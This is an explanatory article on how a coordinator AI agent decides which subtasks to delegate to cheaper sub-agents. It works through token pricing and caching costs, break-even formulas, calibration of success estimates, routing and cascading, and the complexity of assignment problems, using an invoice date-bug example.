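# Delegating Tasks to Cheaper AI Agents: Estimating Difficulty and Capability

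## What handing work to a cheaper agent involves

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a file search or a command line, and reading the results. The most capable models, usually called frontier models, are also among the most expensive to run, and much of a long job needs little of their capability. Developers therefore build systems in which one strong agent, the coordinator, is responsible for the whole task and starts cheaper agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of it. The savings depend on how well the coordinator can predict which parts a cheaper agent will get right, and with which tools.

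For example, a customer of an accounting program might report that invoices issued on 29 February show the wrong due date. The coordinator must find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Finding the code means searching the project for terms like "due date" and opening a dozen files, most of them irrelevant. To reproduce the bug, an agent writes a short script that creates such an invoice and prints the wrong date. The fix may be two lines long, but writing it requires understanding how the rest of the program depends on its date functions. Testing means running the project's tests and reading a long log.

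The coordinator can delegate the search, the script and the test run at fairly low risk because it can check each result quickly: a file and line number, a script that prints the wrong date, a log with no failures. Delegating the fix is riskier because a wrong patch can look right and pass the existing tests. In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) built a system that divides coding work roughly this way and counted what the small model did. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, its sub-agents made about 24 code searches per task, read about 30 files or parts of files, ran the tests 12 times and ran five scripts of their own. Nearly all the files they wrote were throwaway scripts, and the frontier model wrote the final patch.

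### Why re-reading costs so much

A model by itself only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness (researchers often say "scaffold"), runs the tool calls, starts any sub-agents and manages the context, which is the text the model receives at each step. An agent is a model together with its harness, so the same model in two different harnesses makes two different agents.

Providers charge by the token, a chunk of about four characters, and charge more for output than for input. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the model retains nothing between requests. The harness therefore has to resend the instructions, each earlier message, each opened file and each tool result at every step. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step and 200,000 at the hundredth. Over *n* steps that each add *a*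 tokens, it reads *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, or 10.1 million for a hundred steps. For fifty steps the total is 2.55 million, about a quarter as much.

Prompt caching takes away most of this cost. The provider keeps its processed copy of the start of a prompt, and when the next request begins with exactly the same text, it charges a much lower rate for that part. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the rates for the whole Claude family. These were the prices on 5 December 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

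| Model | Input | Output | Cache write (5 minutes) | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.625 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 10 | 2.50 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | 10 | 0.20 |

The Fable price was about a month old. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported the cut from $10 and $50 on 9 November.

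Fable costs 80 times as much as Haiku for fresh input and output, but most of an agent's bill comes from other charges, where the gap is smaller. Leaving output aside, the hundred-step run above would cost about $81 on Fable without caching and about $4 with it. On Haiku, with caching, it would cost about 47 cents, an eighth of the Fable price. The gap narrows because prompts in the second half of the run exceed 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that limit, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Two separate Haiku runs of fifty steps, each starting from an empty context, would cost 7 cents together, so a small model is cheapest on short, self-contained jobs.

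*Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer blog, suggests Haiku or Sonnet for sub-agents that search files. It also notes that Opus costs half as much as Fable per input and output token. Cache reads cost the same on both, so moving the hundred-step run from Fable to Opus saves only about a quarter of the input bill.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured runs by eight frontier models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching on. The average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code.

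Handing over the search for the date bug therefore saves money in two ways. The sub-agent's steps are cheaper, and what it reads never enters the coordinator's context. If Fable does a thirty-step search itself, it carries 60,000 tokens of search results through the remaining seventy steps, which costs 84 cents in cache reads. Carrying a 1,000-token report from a sub-agent through the same steps costs 1.4 cents.

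By default, a cache entry expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it. If a coordinator with 150,000 tokens of context waits longer than that for a slow sub-agent, its next request costs $1.50 on Fable instead of 3 cents. Switching models mid-conversation has the same effect, because each model has a separate cache. This is one reason developers keep the main conversation on one model and start a separate sub-agent with a fresh context.

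### What the coordinator sets

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes any sub-agent by four settings: instruction, context, tools and model. The instruction states the goal and what counts as success, the context is the background the sub-agent receives, the tools determine what it can do, and the model does the reasoning. The instruction and context form the sub-agent's working memory, while the tools and model make up its capabilities. For the invoice bug, the instruction might be to find the function that computes due dates and return its file and line. The context would be the customer's report and a list of the project's folders, the tools would be search and read-only access, and the model would be Haiku.

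Claude Code works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a developer defines a sub-agent in a short file containing a description, a list of tools, a model and a system prompt (the sub-agent's standing instructions). The sub-agent then works in its own context and returns only a summary.

A bad choice in any one of the four can make a subtask fail even when the other three are good. Haiku may be able to reproduce the date bug, but it will fail if the brief leaves out which country's payment rules apply, and no model can reproduce the bug without a tool that runs code. The coordinator therefore cannot conclude from a sub-agent's failure alone that the model was too weak.

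### Difficulty belongs to the pairing

When delegating a task, the coordinator needs to know the chance that a particular agent, with particular tools, will fail. From here on, "difficulty" means that chance, so it depends on the agent and tools as well as the task. A "capability estimate" is the coordinator's probability that a given agent with given tools will complete a given subtask.

Human estimates of difficulty only loosely predict how hard a task is for an agent. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each task would take a professional developer, and Bai and colleagues compared these with the number of tokens that agents used. The rank correlation was 0.32. About 11% of the tasks estimated at more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average task estimated at under fifteen minutes. This evidence is indirect because tokens measure effort rather than failure,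 but it suggests that sorting subtasks by how hard they look to a person is unreliable.

How much depends on the model and how much on the harness? Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, took public results from SWE-bench Verified and fitted the equation

logit P(success) = ability of the agent − difficulty of the task,

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. (Difficulty in this equation is a fixed number for each task, the same for every agent; the chance of failure still depends on both terms.) Bulut then split ability into a part for the model, a part for the harness and a part for the particular pairing. Most models on the leaderboard appear in only one harness, which makes the parts hard to separate. In the 35 runs where models and harnesses do cross, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the pairing for 5%. The intervals are wide: the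 harness share could be anything from 2% to 39%.

So the model matters most, and a coordinator can learn a good deal about an agent from its model alone. But some harnesses change a model's results enough that a handover could fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result, 53% of tasks solved, in an agent built by the software company EPAM. GPT-4o solved 26% in that agent and 38% to 39% in two other harnesses.

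Those figures are averages over hundreds of tasks, but a coordinator decides about one subtask at a time, and the harness may matter more at that level. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing the harness can strongly affect which tasks an agent solves, even when no harness is better overall. The consistency of model rankings across harnesses ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test (a very uncertain figure) to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard.

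In a much smaller experiment, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four harnesses on the same 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the harness changed GPT-4o's score by four tasks, and one harness tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the cheaper Haiku 4.5. The gap between a strong model and its cheaper substitute is the comparison that matters to a coordinator, but chance variation in a single run was about two tasks, so these results are at most a hint.

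### Routers, cascades and coordinators

Routers and cascades are two older ways to combine cheap and expensive models. A router picks one model for a task before any model has tried it. A cascade tries a cheap model first and moves to a stronger one if the result looks poor.

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) shows that routing and cascading depend on different kinds of estimate. A router needs a forecast of how well each model will do. The paper's optimal router picks the model with the highest *q* − *λc*, where *q* is the forecast quality, *c* the expected cost and *λ* the weight on cost (ties need an extra rule). If the forecasts are wrong, the rule will choose the wrong model. A cascade can use a cruder forecast, but it needs a reliable judgement of how good an answer is after a model has produced it.

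A router would send the whole invoice bug fix to either Haiku or Fable. A cascade would give Haiku the whole repair first, then give it to Fable if Haiku's result looked bad. A coordinator running on Fable would have Haiku look for the date function and run the tests, but would write the fix itself. Gu and Lin stress that routers and cascades, unlike coordinators, require the cheap model to solve the whole task alone, which very small models can rarely do. MiniCPM5-2B, a model small enough for a laptop, solved none of 30 DeepSWE tasks by itself, but it could still do the searching and testing for a stronger model.

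Staying in charge adds to the cost because the coordinator must write each brief and read each report at frontier prices. The coordinator also needs both kinds of estimate: a forecast before it hands over a subtask and a judgement of the report afterwards.

### When is an estimate good?

Calibration and discrimination are two separate ways to grade a coordinator's estimates of a small model's chance of completing each subtask. Calibration is how closely the estimated probabilities match the actual success rates. Discrimination is how well the estimates rank the subtasks that succeed above those that fail. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

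Suppose a cheaper agent will succeed at five of ten subtasks. A coordinator that estimates a 50% chance of success for every subtask is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its estimates are no help in choosing which five to hand over. If it instead estimates 95% for the five that will succeed and 85% for the five that will fail, its ranking is perfect and its AUROC is 1, but its average estimate is 90% and the success rate is 50%. If it delegates anything above 80%, it will hand over all ten and half will fail.

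A more realistic coordinator might estimate an 80% chance of success for five subtasks, of which four succeed, and 20% for the other five, of which one succeeds, so its calibration is exact. There are 25 ways to pair a success with a failure. The success has the higher estimate in 16 pairs, the failure does in one, and the two are tied in eight. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.8.

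Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. With enough past results, a developer can learn that subtasks this coordinator rates at 85% fail, and move the threshold to 90%. Moving the threshold doesn't help with the coordinator that estimated 50% every time, because its estimates don't distinguish one subtask from another.

### Earlier work

The underlying questions are much older than language models. In 1976 John Rice described the algorithm selection problem, which is to find a rule that uses a problem's measurable features to pick the best of several algorithms for solving it. Routing is the same problem with models in place of algorithms. In Reid Smith's contract net protocol of 1980, a manager program announces a task, other programs bid for it and the manager awards the contract, so information about capability comes from the workers themselves. Among language-model systems, FrugalGPT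 (2023) was an influential early cascade, though Dekoninck and colleagues also cite one by Varshney and Baral from 2022. Hybrid LLM and RouteLLM, both from 2024, trained routers to choose between a weaker and a stronger model. The models in these systems have long been superseded, and the systems mostly handled single questions, without tools or sub-agents.

Evidence on whether coordinators can make good enough estimates comes from theory, router benchmarks and experiments in which models forecast their own success or another agent's. Evidence on what happens when real work depends on those estimates comes from studies of agents' published descriptions, full trials of mixed teams and reports from deployed systems.

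## When a single handover pays, in theory

Take one subtask, such as reproducing the invoice bug. The coordinator can do it itself for *C* dollars, or it can let a cheaper agent try for *c* dollars and spend *v* dollars checking the result. Suppose that the strong model always succeeds and the cheap agent succeeds with probability *p*. Suppose also that the check catches every failure, after which the coordinator does the work itself. Delegating then costs, on average,

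*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is less than *C* when

*p* > (*c* + *v*)/*C*.

If the attempt costs $0.10, the check $0.15 and the strong model $1, the break-even success rate is 25%, so an agent that succeeds only 30% of the time is still worth trying. The check costs more than the attempt because the coordinator reads the report at frontier-model prices.

Most checks let some failures through. Let the check miss a fraction *m* of them, and let each missed failure cost *L* dollars, perhaps because customers get wrong invoices and someone has to correct the accounts. The expected cost becomes

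*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *m*)*C* + *mL*],

and the break-even probability becomes

1 − (*C* − *c* − *v*)/[(1 − *m*)*C* + *mL*].

If the check misses 20% of failures and each missed failure costs $10, the break-even success rate rises from 0.25 to about 0.73. The average cost of a failure rises from $1, for redoing the task, to $2.80. Of that, 80 cents is for redoing the failures the check catches and $2 is for the ones it misses.

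A coordinator that estimates the cheap agent's chance of success at 0.80 expects to pay $0.81 and save $0.19. If the true chance is 0.65, it pays $1.23 on average and should have kept the work. With a perfect check, a coordinator that makes the same error expects to pay $0.45 and actually pays $0.60 on average, which still saves $0.40. An estimation error leads to a wrong decision only when the estimate and the true chance fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. Cheap, reliable checking lowers that point so much that few errors change the decision.

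### What a check is worth

The same formula shows how much a coordinator should spend on checking. All four rows below assume a $0.10 attempt, a $1 strong model and a $10 loss for each missed failure.

| Check | Break-even *p* | Cost if *p* is 0.80 | Cost if *p* is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | $2.10 | $3.60 |
| $0.15, misses 20% of failures | 0.73 | $0.81 | $1.23 |
| $0.40, misses 2% | 0.58 | $0.74 | $0.91 |
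| $0.15, misses none | 0.25 | $0.45 | $0.60 |

Paying 25 cents more for the stricter check saves money at both success rates. It also makes a wrong estimate less expensive, because the gap between the last two columns shrinks from 42 cents to 18. If a coordinator's estimates may be wrong, it can therefore pay for a stricter check instead of trying to improve them. For the invoice bug, the break-even point is low for the script, which is easy to check, and much higher for the fix.

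Checks also reject good work. If a check rejects a fraction *r* of correct results, the cheap agent's useful success rate is *p*(1 − *r*). Rejecting 20% of correct results raises the break-even in the perfect case from 0.25 to 0.31. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) states that a cheap first stage saves money if the fraction of its answers that the check accepts is higher than the cheap model's cost divided by the expensive model's. The paper warns that a check can meet this condition by accepting wrong answers.

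In one of their own tests, GPT-6 Luna answered 1,319 school mathematics problems, a second call to Luna rated its confidence in each answer, and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol redid the ones that Luna doubted. The pair got 97.95% right, compared with 97.88% for Sol alone, and cost 2.19 times less. Leaving out the price of the confidence checks would have raised that figure to 2.70. In a later set of tests, 81% of the answers that one paid checker accepted were wrong, even though it required a confidence of 90 out of 100. A program that compared answers with the source material accepted only 27% of first attempts, but all of those were right.

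In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested the scheme with an effectively perfect check, the benchmark's own grader. They kept the model the same and varied its reasoning effort, which controls how much it thinks before acting. Each model ran at its lowest effort and tried again at its highest only if the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 83.0% this way, against 76.1% at its highest effort alone, and cost 8.7% less. A second attempt and a perfect grader make a higher score almost automatic. Savings are less certain, since four of the eight models cost more on this benchmark under the scheme than at their highest effort.

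### Before and after the attempt

The break-even rule needs an estimate made before the cheap agent starts. Once the result is back, the attempt and the check are already paid for, so the coordinator only has to weigh the $1 cost of redoing the work against the risk of losing $10 if the result is wrong. It should redo the work if the chance of an error is above 10%.

Suppose *p* is 0.65 and the check misses 20% of failures. Of 100 results, the 65 right ones pass and so do 7 of the 35 wrong ones, so a result that passes has a 9.7% chance of being wrong. Accepting it is still slightly better than redoing it, even though the handover was a mistake. Elbakoury and colleagues give the general rule that a system should escalate when the expected improvement is worth the full cost of the next stage. Before any attempt, the relevant figure is the difference between the two models' costs, but a system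 that keeps using that difference afterwards will escalate too often.

Dekoninck and colleagues treat both decisions as versions of one optimisation problem. For routing, the problem is to choose the probability of sending each query to each model so as to maximise expected quality while keeping expected cost within a budget. Quality and cost are both linear in those probabilities, so a developer can decide each query separately using the rule of maximising quality minus *λ* times cost, where *λ* is a single exchange rate between the two. The developer finds *λ* from past data, and a tighter budget gives a higher value.

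In their two-model example, the first model costs 0.9 and the second costs 1, and *λ* is 1:

| Query | Quality of first model | Quality of second model | Quality minus cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 and −0.5 | First |
| Code | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 and −0.2 | Second |
| General | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 and −0.1 | Either |

On tied queries, the router picks at random, in the proportion that spends exactly the budget. The rule agrees with the break-even figures above. If a failure costs $10, a dollar is worth a tenth of a success, so *λ* is 0.1. The rule then chooses the cheap agent when *p* − 0.01 is greater than 1 − 0.1, which means *p* is above 0.91, the break-even figure for a handover with no check.

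A router saves very little money if its estimates are calibrated but the same for every query. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine one that chooses between a cheap model that is right 90% of the time and a frontier model that is right 99% of the time. To reach 98% accuracy, it must send 89% of requests to the frontier model. Even if that model costs 25 times as much, the bill falls by only about a tenth.

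Dekoninck and colleagues treat each step of a cascade as a new routing problem. The options are to stop, run the next model, run the next two, and so on. Each option costs the sum of its models' prices, and its quality is the expected quality of the best answer from those models. Looking several models ahead matters because the next model may be poor and the one after it excellent.

They give an example with two models. The first returns a long answer with only 30% confidence, so the system lowers its quality estimates to 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, and raises the costs to 1 and 2. With *λ* at 0.1, stopping scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and continuing scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the cascade runs the second model. With *λ* at 1, the scores are −0.7 and −2.4, so it stops.

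Earlier cascades mostly escalated whenever an answer's score fell below a fixed threshold. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal only if the system's estimates for the remaining models are the same for every query. They also combine cascading with routing in "cascade routing", which can start with any model and then move to any other. Cascading is worthwhile only if seeing an answer improves the estimate a good deal. Otherwise, routing directly is cheaper.

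Their tests show how much the results depend on the estimates. Each score below is the area under the curve of quality against cost, in percent, which is roughly the average quality across a range of budgets.

| Strategy | RouterBench, low noise | RouterBench, high noise | SWE-Bench | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing models blindly | 69.2 | 69.2 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| Routing | 81.2 | 71.3 | 40.5 | 58.2 |
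| Threshold cascade | 82.3 | 69.4 | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| Optimal cascade | 83.1 | 70.2 | 53.2 | 48.7 |
| Cascade routing | 84.3 | 72.7 | 54.2 | 58.2 |

RouterBench is a collection of recorded answers from eleven models to questions from seven benchmarks; the figures above use five of the models. The researchers simulated the estimates in this test by adding random noise to the true quality and cost of each answer. Routing beat blind mixing by 12 points with little noise and by 2 points with a lot. The experiment measures how much accurate estimates would help, but not whether a real estimator can produce them, which the router benchmarks test.

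On SWE-Bench, the larger set of coding tasks from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn, the cascades could run the benchmark's own tests on each answer. Routers had only weak forecasts and gained nothing. The threshold cascade also did badly, because with a pass-or-fail score it can only accept every answer or keep escalating even when no model can solve the task. The optimal cascade gained almost 13 points over blind mixing, but in practice a coordinator rarely has tests that settle whether a patch is right.

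In the last column, by contrast, two Qwen models, one specialised in mathematics and one in code, received questions of both kinds. The estimator's input included the benchmark each question came from, so its forecasts were accurate and routing did as well as any other method. On other benchmarks, where no good estimator exists, cascade routing beat the alternatives by at most 1.2 points.

### Sorting first or trying first

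Economists have studied the same choice in firms. Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) asks who should learn to solve which problems. If it is easy to tell which specialist a problem needs, the firm can send it directly to that specialist. When matching problems to specialists is hard, a hierarchy works better. Production workers learn to handle the common or easy problems and pass the rest up to specialised problem solvers.

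The earlier prices show when a coordinator should sort tasks by difficulty and when it should try the cheap agent first. If the cheap agent can do 80% of tasks, a sorter that is always right would bring the cost to $0.28 per task plus the sorter's own price, because easy tasks cost $0.10, hard ones cost $1 and nothing needs checking. Trying the cheap agent first with a perfect check costs $0.45, so perfect sorting is worth up to $0.17 a task. But if the sorter mistakes one hard task in ten for an easy one, 2% of all tasks fail unnoticed at $10 each. The cost then rises to $0.46 even if the sorting is free, which makes trying first slightly better. If the check misses 20% of failures, though, trying first costs $0.81, far more than the $0.46 with the imperfect sorter.

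*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) includes a rule called *review-and-escalate*, which is close to Garicano's hierarchy. Work starts at the lowest plausible tier of models, and the tier above reviews it. After one failure, the work goes back with feedback. After a second, it moves up a tier, eventually reaching the person in charge. Choosing the lowest plausible tier still requires predicting which models could do the task, so the system does some sorting before any model attempts it.

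Sending failed work back to the same agent can be cheaper than escalating. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the expected cost of retrying until a perfect check accepts the result, which is (*c* + *v*)/*p* in the notation used here. At a success rate of 0.80, that is 31 cents, against 45 cents for escalating after one failure. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. But an agent that failed because its brief left out the payment rules will fail again. Retries also give wrong results more chances to pass an imperfect check. At a success rate of 0.65, with a check that misses 20% of failures, 9.7% of final results are wrong if the agent keeps retrying, compared with 7% if the coordinator takes over after the first rejection.

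The parallel with firms has limits. In Garicano's theory, workers choose what to learn, whereas a coordinator has to work with what a model already knows. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* surveys later work and reports that the evidence, though still at an early stage, supports many of the theory's main predictions, but this evidence is about people in companies.

### Which agents, and for which tasks

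Choosing between agents is useful only if the agents differ. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit by dividing the accuracy of using the best agent for each kind of task by the accuracy of picking agents at random. Suppose two kinds of task are equally common. If both agents succeed 60% of the time on both kinds, the ratio is 1 and there is no benefit to choosing. If one agent succeeds at 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second, and the other agent does the reverse, the ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

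Random choice is an easy baseline to beat. If a strong agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task and a weak one 60%, the ratio of the success rate from careful choice to that from random choice is 1.2, but always using the strong agent does just as well as choosing carefully. A coordinator with cheaper helpers is usually in this position, so it can gain only a lower cost by delegating.

Bhatt and colleagues account for cost by dividing an agent's estimated correctness by its price. An agent that succeeds half the time for $0.10 therefore ranks above one that always succeeds for $1. This ranking makes sense if a free, perfect check lets the cheap agent retry. If nobody checks and each failure costs $10, the cheap agent costs $5.10 per task on average.

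*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a person (here, the coordinator) must trust an AI agent before delegating decisions to it, when the agent's beliefs and goals may differ from the person's. To be willing to delegate no matter what the decision is, the person needs "total trust", which means that on learning the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the person must come to expect at least *t* as well. When goals can differ as well as beliefs, the agent's goals must also match the person's almost perfectly.

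Delegating only one kind of decision requires much less of the agent. In one example, an agent gives a 60% chance of rain whenever it will rain and 40% whenever it won't. Its probabilities are poorly calibrated, but they separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. Someone who knows only that the chance of rain is 50% does at least as well by letting this agent decide whether to take a bet on rain as by deciding alone, whatever the price of the bet.

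Another example shows how different goals can outweigh the benefit of better information. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so opening it is worth 2 on average. Before deciding for Alice, Bob learns one value that the box does not contain. If Bob wanted exactly what Alice wants, his decisions would be worth 2.33 to her. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's, at random. When he acts on that payoff, his decisions are worth only 1.92 to her, so she does better by deciding for herself.

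Alice delegates to Bob because he knows more than she does, whereas a coordinator delegates to a small model because it is cheap, even though it usually knows less than the coordinator. The distinction between broad and narrow trust still applies: a coordinator can use an agent for searches without trusting it with patches. It also needs a separate success rate for each kind of task. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that is right on 99% of requests but fails every question about a certain type of drug interaction, a failure that the overall average would hide.

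### Where the simple rule breaks down

The derivation assumed that the strong model always succeeds. Suppose instead that it fails unnoticed on 5% of tasks, and that the cheap agent fails on all of those too. Keeping the work then costs $1.50 on average, of which those failures account for 50 cents. With the check that misses 20%, break-even falls slightly, from 0.73 to 0.70.

Shared failures do more damage to a cascade that decides by a confidence score. In the mathematics test, Sol was right on 97.88% of all questions but on only 94.12% of those that Luna's check had rejected. Escalating a question that the stronger model will also get wrong wastes the money. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives how much accuracy a score adds in a two-model cascade, compared with escalating the same number of questions at random and averaged over all escalation rates:

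gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(*A* − ½) − *b*(1 − *b*)(*B* − ½).

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of questions that the cheap and strong models get right, and *A* and *B* are the score's AUROC for predicting when each is right. Suppose the cheap model gets 60% right, the strong one 80%, and *A* is 0.8. If the score doesn't help predict when the strong model is right, *B* is 0.5 and the gain is 7.2 percentage points. If the score mostly reflects how hard the question is for any model, *B* might also be 0.8, and the gain drops to 2.4 points.

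In a cascade of three models, the cheapest can be worth keeping even when it fails the two-model rule. Elbakoury and colleagues construct an example with models that cost 1, 2 and 100. The check accepts only 10% of the cheapest model's answers, far below the 50% the rule requires. Yet removing that model raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22, because the middle model's check wrongly rejects its answers to those same 10% of questions and sends them to the most expensive model. Such cases seem to be uncommon. Bouchard built cascades from eight models on five benchmarks and found that pairs beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points, while longer cascades added at most 0.43 points. Those benchmarks consist of single questions, without tools or long runs.

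Fixed prices are another simplification. Hard tasks tend to be longer, and Elbakoury and colleagues show that this can make a forecast of savings much too high. If 2% of requests go to a model 25 times as expensive, the bill should fall by a factor of about 17. If those requests are also 100 times as long as the rest, it falls by a factor of only 1.46. Redoing a failed subtask may also not cost exactly *C*, because the coordinator might reuse half of a broken script or lose time to a misleading report. The $10 loss isn't really constant either, since in a job with many parts a wrong file location can spoil every step that depends on it.

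## Why many handovers make a planning problem

The break-even rule takes a subtask as given, along with the worker's chance of success and the price of redoing the work. In a job with many parts, the coordinator's choices change these numbers. How it splits the job affects how hard each part is, and money spent on one part can't be spent on the next.

### One objective for the whole job

Recent papers write the whole problem as a single quantity to maximise. In *SkillOrchestra* (2026), a controller works in turns. At each turn it picks a type of operation, such as searching or coding, and a model and tools to carry it out. It tries to maximise the expected value of

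*R* − *λ*(*C*₀ + *C*₁ + … + *C*ₜ),

where *R* is the reward for the finished job, each *C* is the cost of one turn and *λ* has the same meaning as in the router's rule, to which this reduces with a single turn and no tools. With many turns, costs build up one turn at a time but the reward depends on the whole job, so the controller can't judge a turn by itself. Ruan and colleagues use the same form, with a reward of 1 if the job succeeds and 0 if it fails.

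In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model both to split tasks and to choose a worker for each part. A run with a right final answer earned a reward of 1 − *αĉ*, where *ĉ* is the run's cost on a scale from 0 to 1 and *α* was 0.1. A right answer therefore earned between 0.9 and 1, while a wrong answer earned at most 0.1, for a well-formed plan, so the model could not do well by giving cheap wrong answers. Under this reward, even the largest possible saving justifies giving up only about ten percentage points of accuracy.

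Neither formula contains the success probabilities on which the best choice depends. The controller has to learn or estimate them.

### Dividing and assigning depend on each other

Suppose the coordinator wants to find and reproduce the invoice bug. It can hand this over as one subtask or as two. Doing it all itself costs $1, or 50 cents for each half. A check costs 15 cents whatever its subject and catches every failure, after which the coordinator redoes that part. A small model succeeds 30% of the time on the whole subtask and 90% on each half, and its attempts cost 10 cents and 5 cents. A mid-priced model costs twice as much and succeeds 90% of the time on the whole and 95% on each half. These are the average total costs:

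| Worker | One subtask | Two subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | $0.95 | $0.50 |
| Mid-priced model | $0.45 | $0.55 |

A coordinator should split the work if it uses the small model, but not if it uses the mid-priced one. If it splits first and then looks for the cheapest worker, it will pay 50 cents and miss the best plan, which costs 45. It also can't choose the worker first without knowing how hard the parts will be.

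The same problem arises with teams of robots. Korsah, Stentz and Dias (2013), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, classify allocation problems by how the value of one assignment depends on others. *Allocation of Multi-Robot Tasks with Task Variants* (2020) describes one of their categories, in which the planner must choose both the subtasks and the robots to do them, and cannot know the best way to divide the task before assigning the robots.

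One approach is to compare several complete plans. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest that a delegator divide the task in several ways, match the subtasks to available workers, and get estimates of success, cost and duration. Five divisions into ten subtasks each, with 20 possible agents, would require 1,000 estimates of success alone, one for each pairing of subtask and agent.

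*Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Subtasks* (2025) describes another approach, used by an earlier system called ADaPT, which splits a task further only if it predicts that the current worker will fail. This avoids a lot of planning but depends on that prediction. Cui and colleagues have one model divide the task and then pick the workers, basing each pick on the plan and the earlier picks. The same reward trains both steps, so the model can learn to divide tasks in ways that suit its workers.

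### How many assignments are there?

Even when the division into subtasks is fixed, the number of possible plans is large. With *n* subtasks, *k* models and *t* sets of tools, each subtask can go to any of *kt* agents, which makes (*kt*)ⁿ possible assignments. Five models and four tool sets give 20 agents, so ten subtasks can be assigned in 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, ways.

Even with that number, the problem is easy if the subtasks don't affect each other and have no shared limit. The coordinator can then pick the best agent for each subtask separately, which takes only 200 evaluations. With a shared budget, it can't choose separately. Suppose a coordinator can afford the strong model for only one of two subtasks, and the cheap model has a 60% chance of success on the first and 70% on the second. The strong model should do the first. If new information lowers the second figure to 50%, the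 strong model should do the second instead, so one revised estimate changes both assignments.

*Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives an example from customer support. With a budget of $5 per thousand runs, the router used a better model only for the two most important subtasks, technical diagnosis and refund calculation, and sent everything else to a cheaper one. With a larger budget, it also used a better model to draft replies.

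Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, identify the shared-budget version as a multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which one option is picked from each group to get the most value within a total cost. If a job succeeds only when every subtask does, and the subtasks are independent, the problem keeps this form when the coordinator uses the logarithm of each success probability as the value. The multiple-choice knapsack problem is NP-hard because it includes the ordinary knapsack problem as a special case. No known algorithm solves every instance exactly in time polynomial in its size, and none exists unless P = NP.

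But Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that knapsack is only weakly hard, so it can be solved exactly and quickly unless the numbers are enormous. With ten subtasks, 20 agents and a $5 budget counted in cents, a standard method needs about 100,000 steps, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

The generalised assignment problem is harder. Each worker has its own capacity, such as a daily usage limit, and both the value of a task and the capacity it takes up can depend on who does it. According to *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Three-Dimensional Knapsack* (2025), this problem is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the best assignment. The best known methods guarantee about 63% of the best possible value. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted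 Allocation and GAP* (2026) proves that guaranteeing more than about 89% is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture, an unproved assumption in complexity theory, is true.

*Approximating Geometric Knapsack via L-packings* (2017) notes that the problem stays APX-hard even when all workers have the same capacity, all tasks are worth the same and their sizes differ only slightly. If the number of workers is fixed, a method can get as close to the best value as desired. But with five workers and a guarantee of 70% of the best value, its running time can grow as the 506th power of the number of tasks, so the method is only of theoretical interest.

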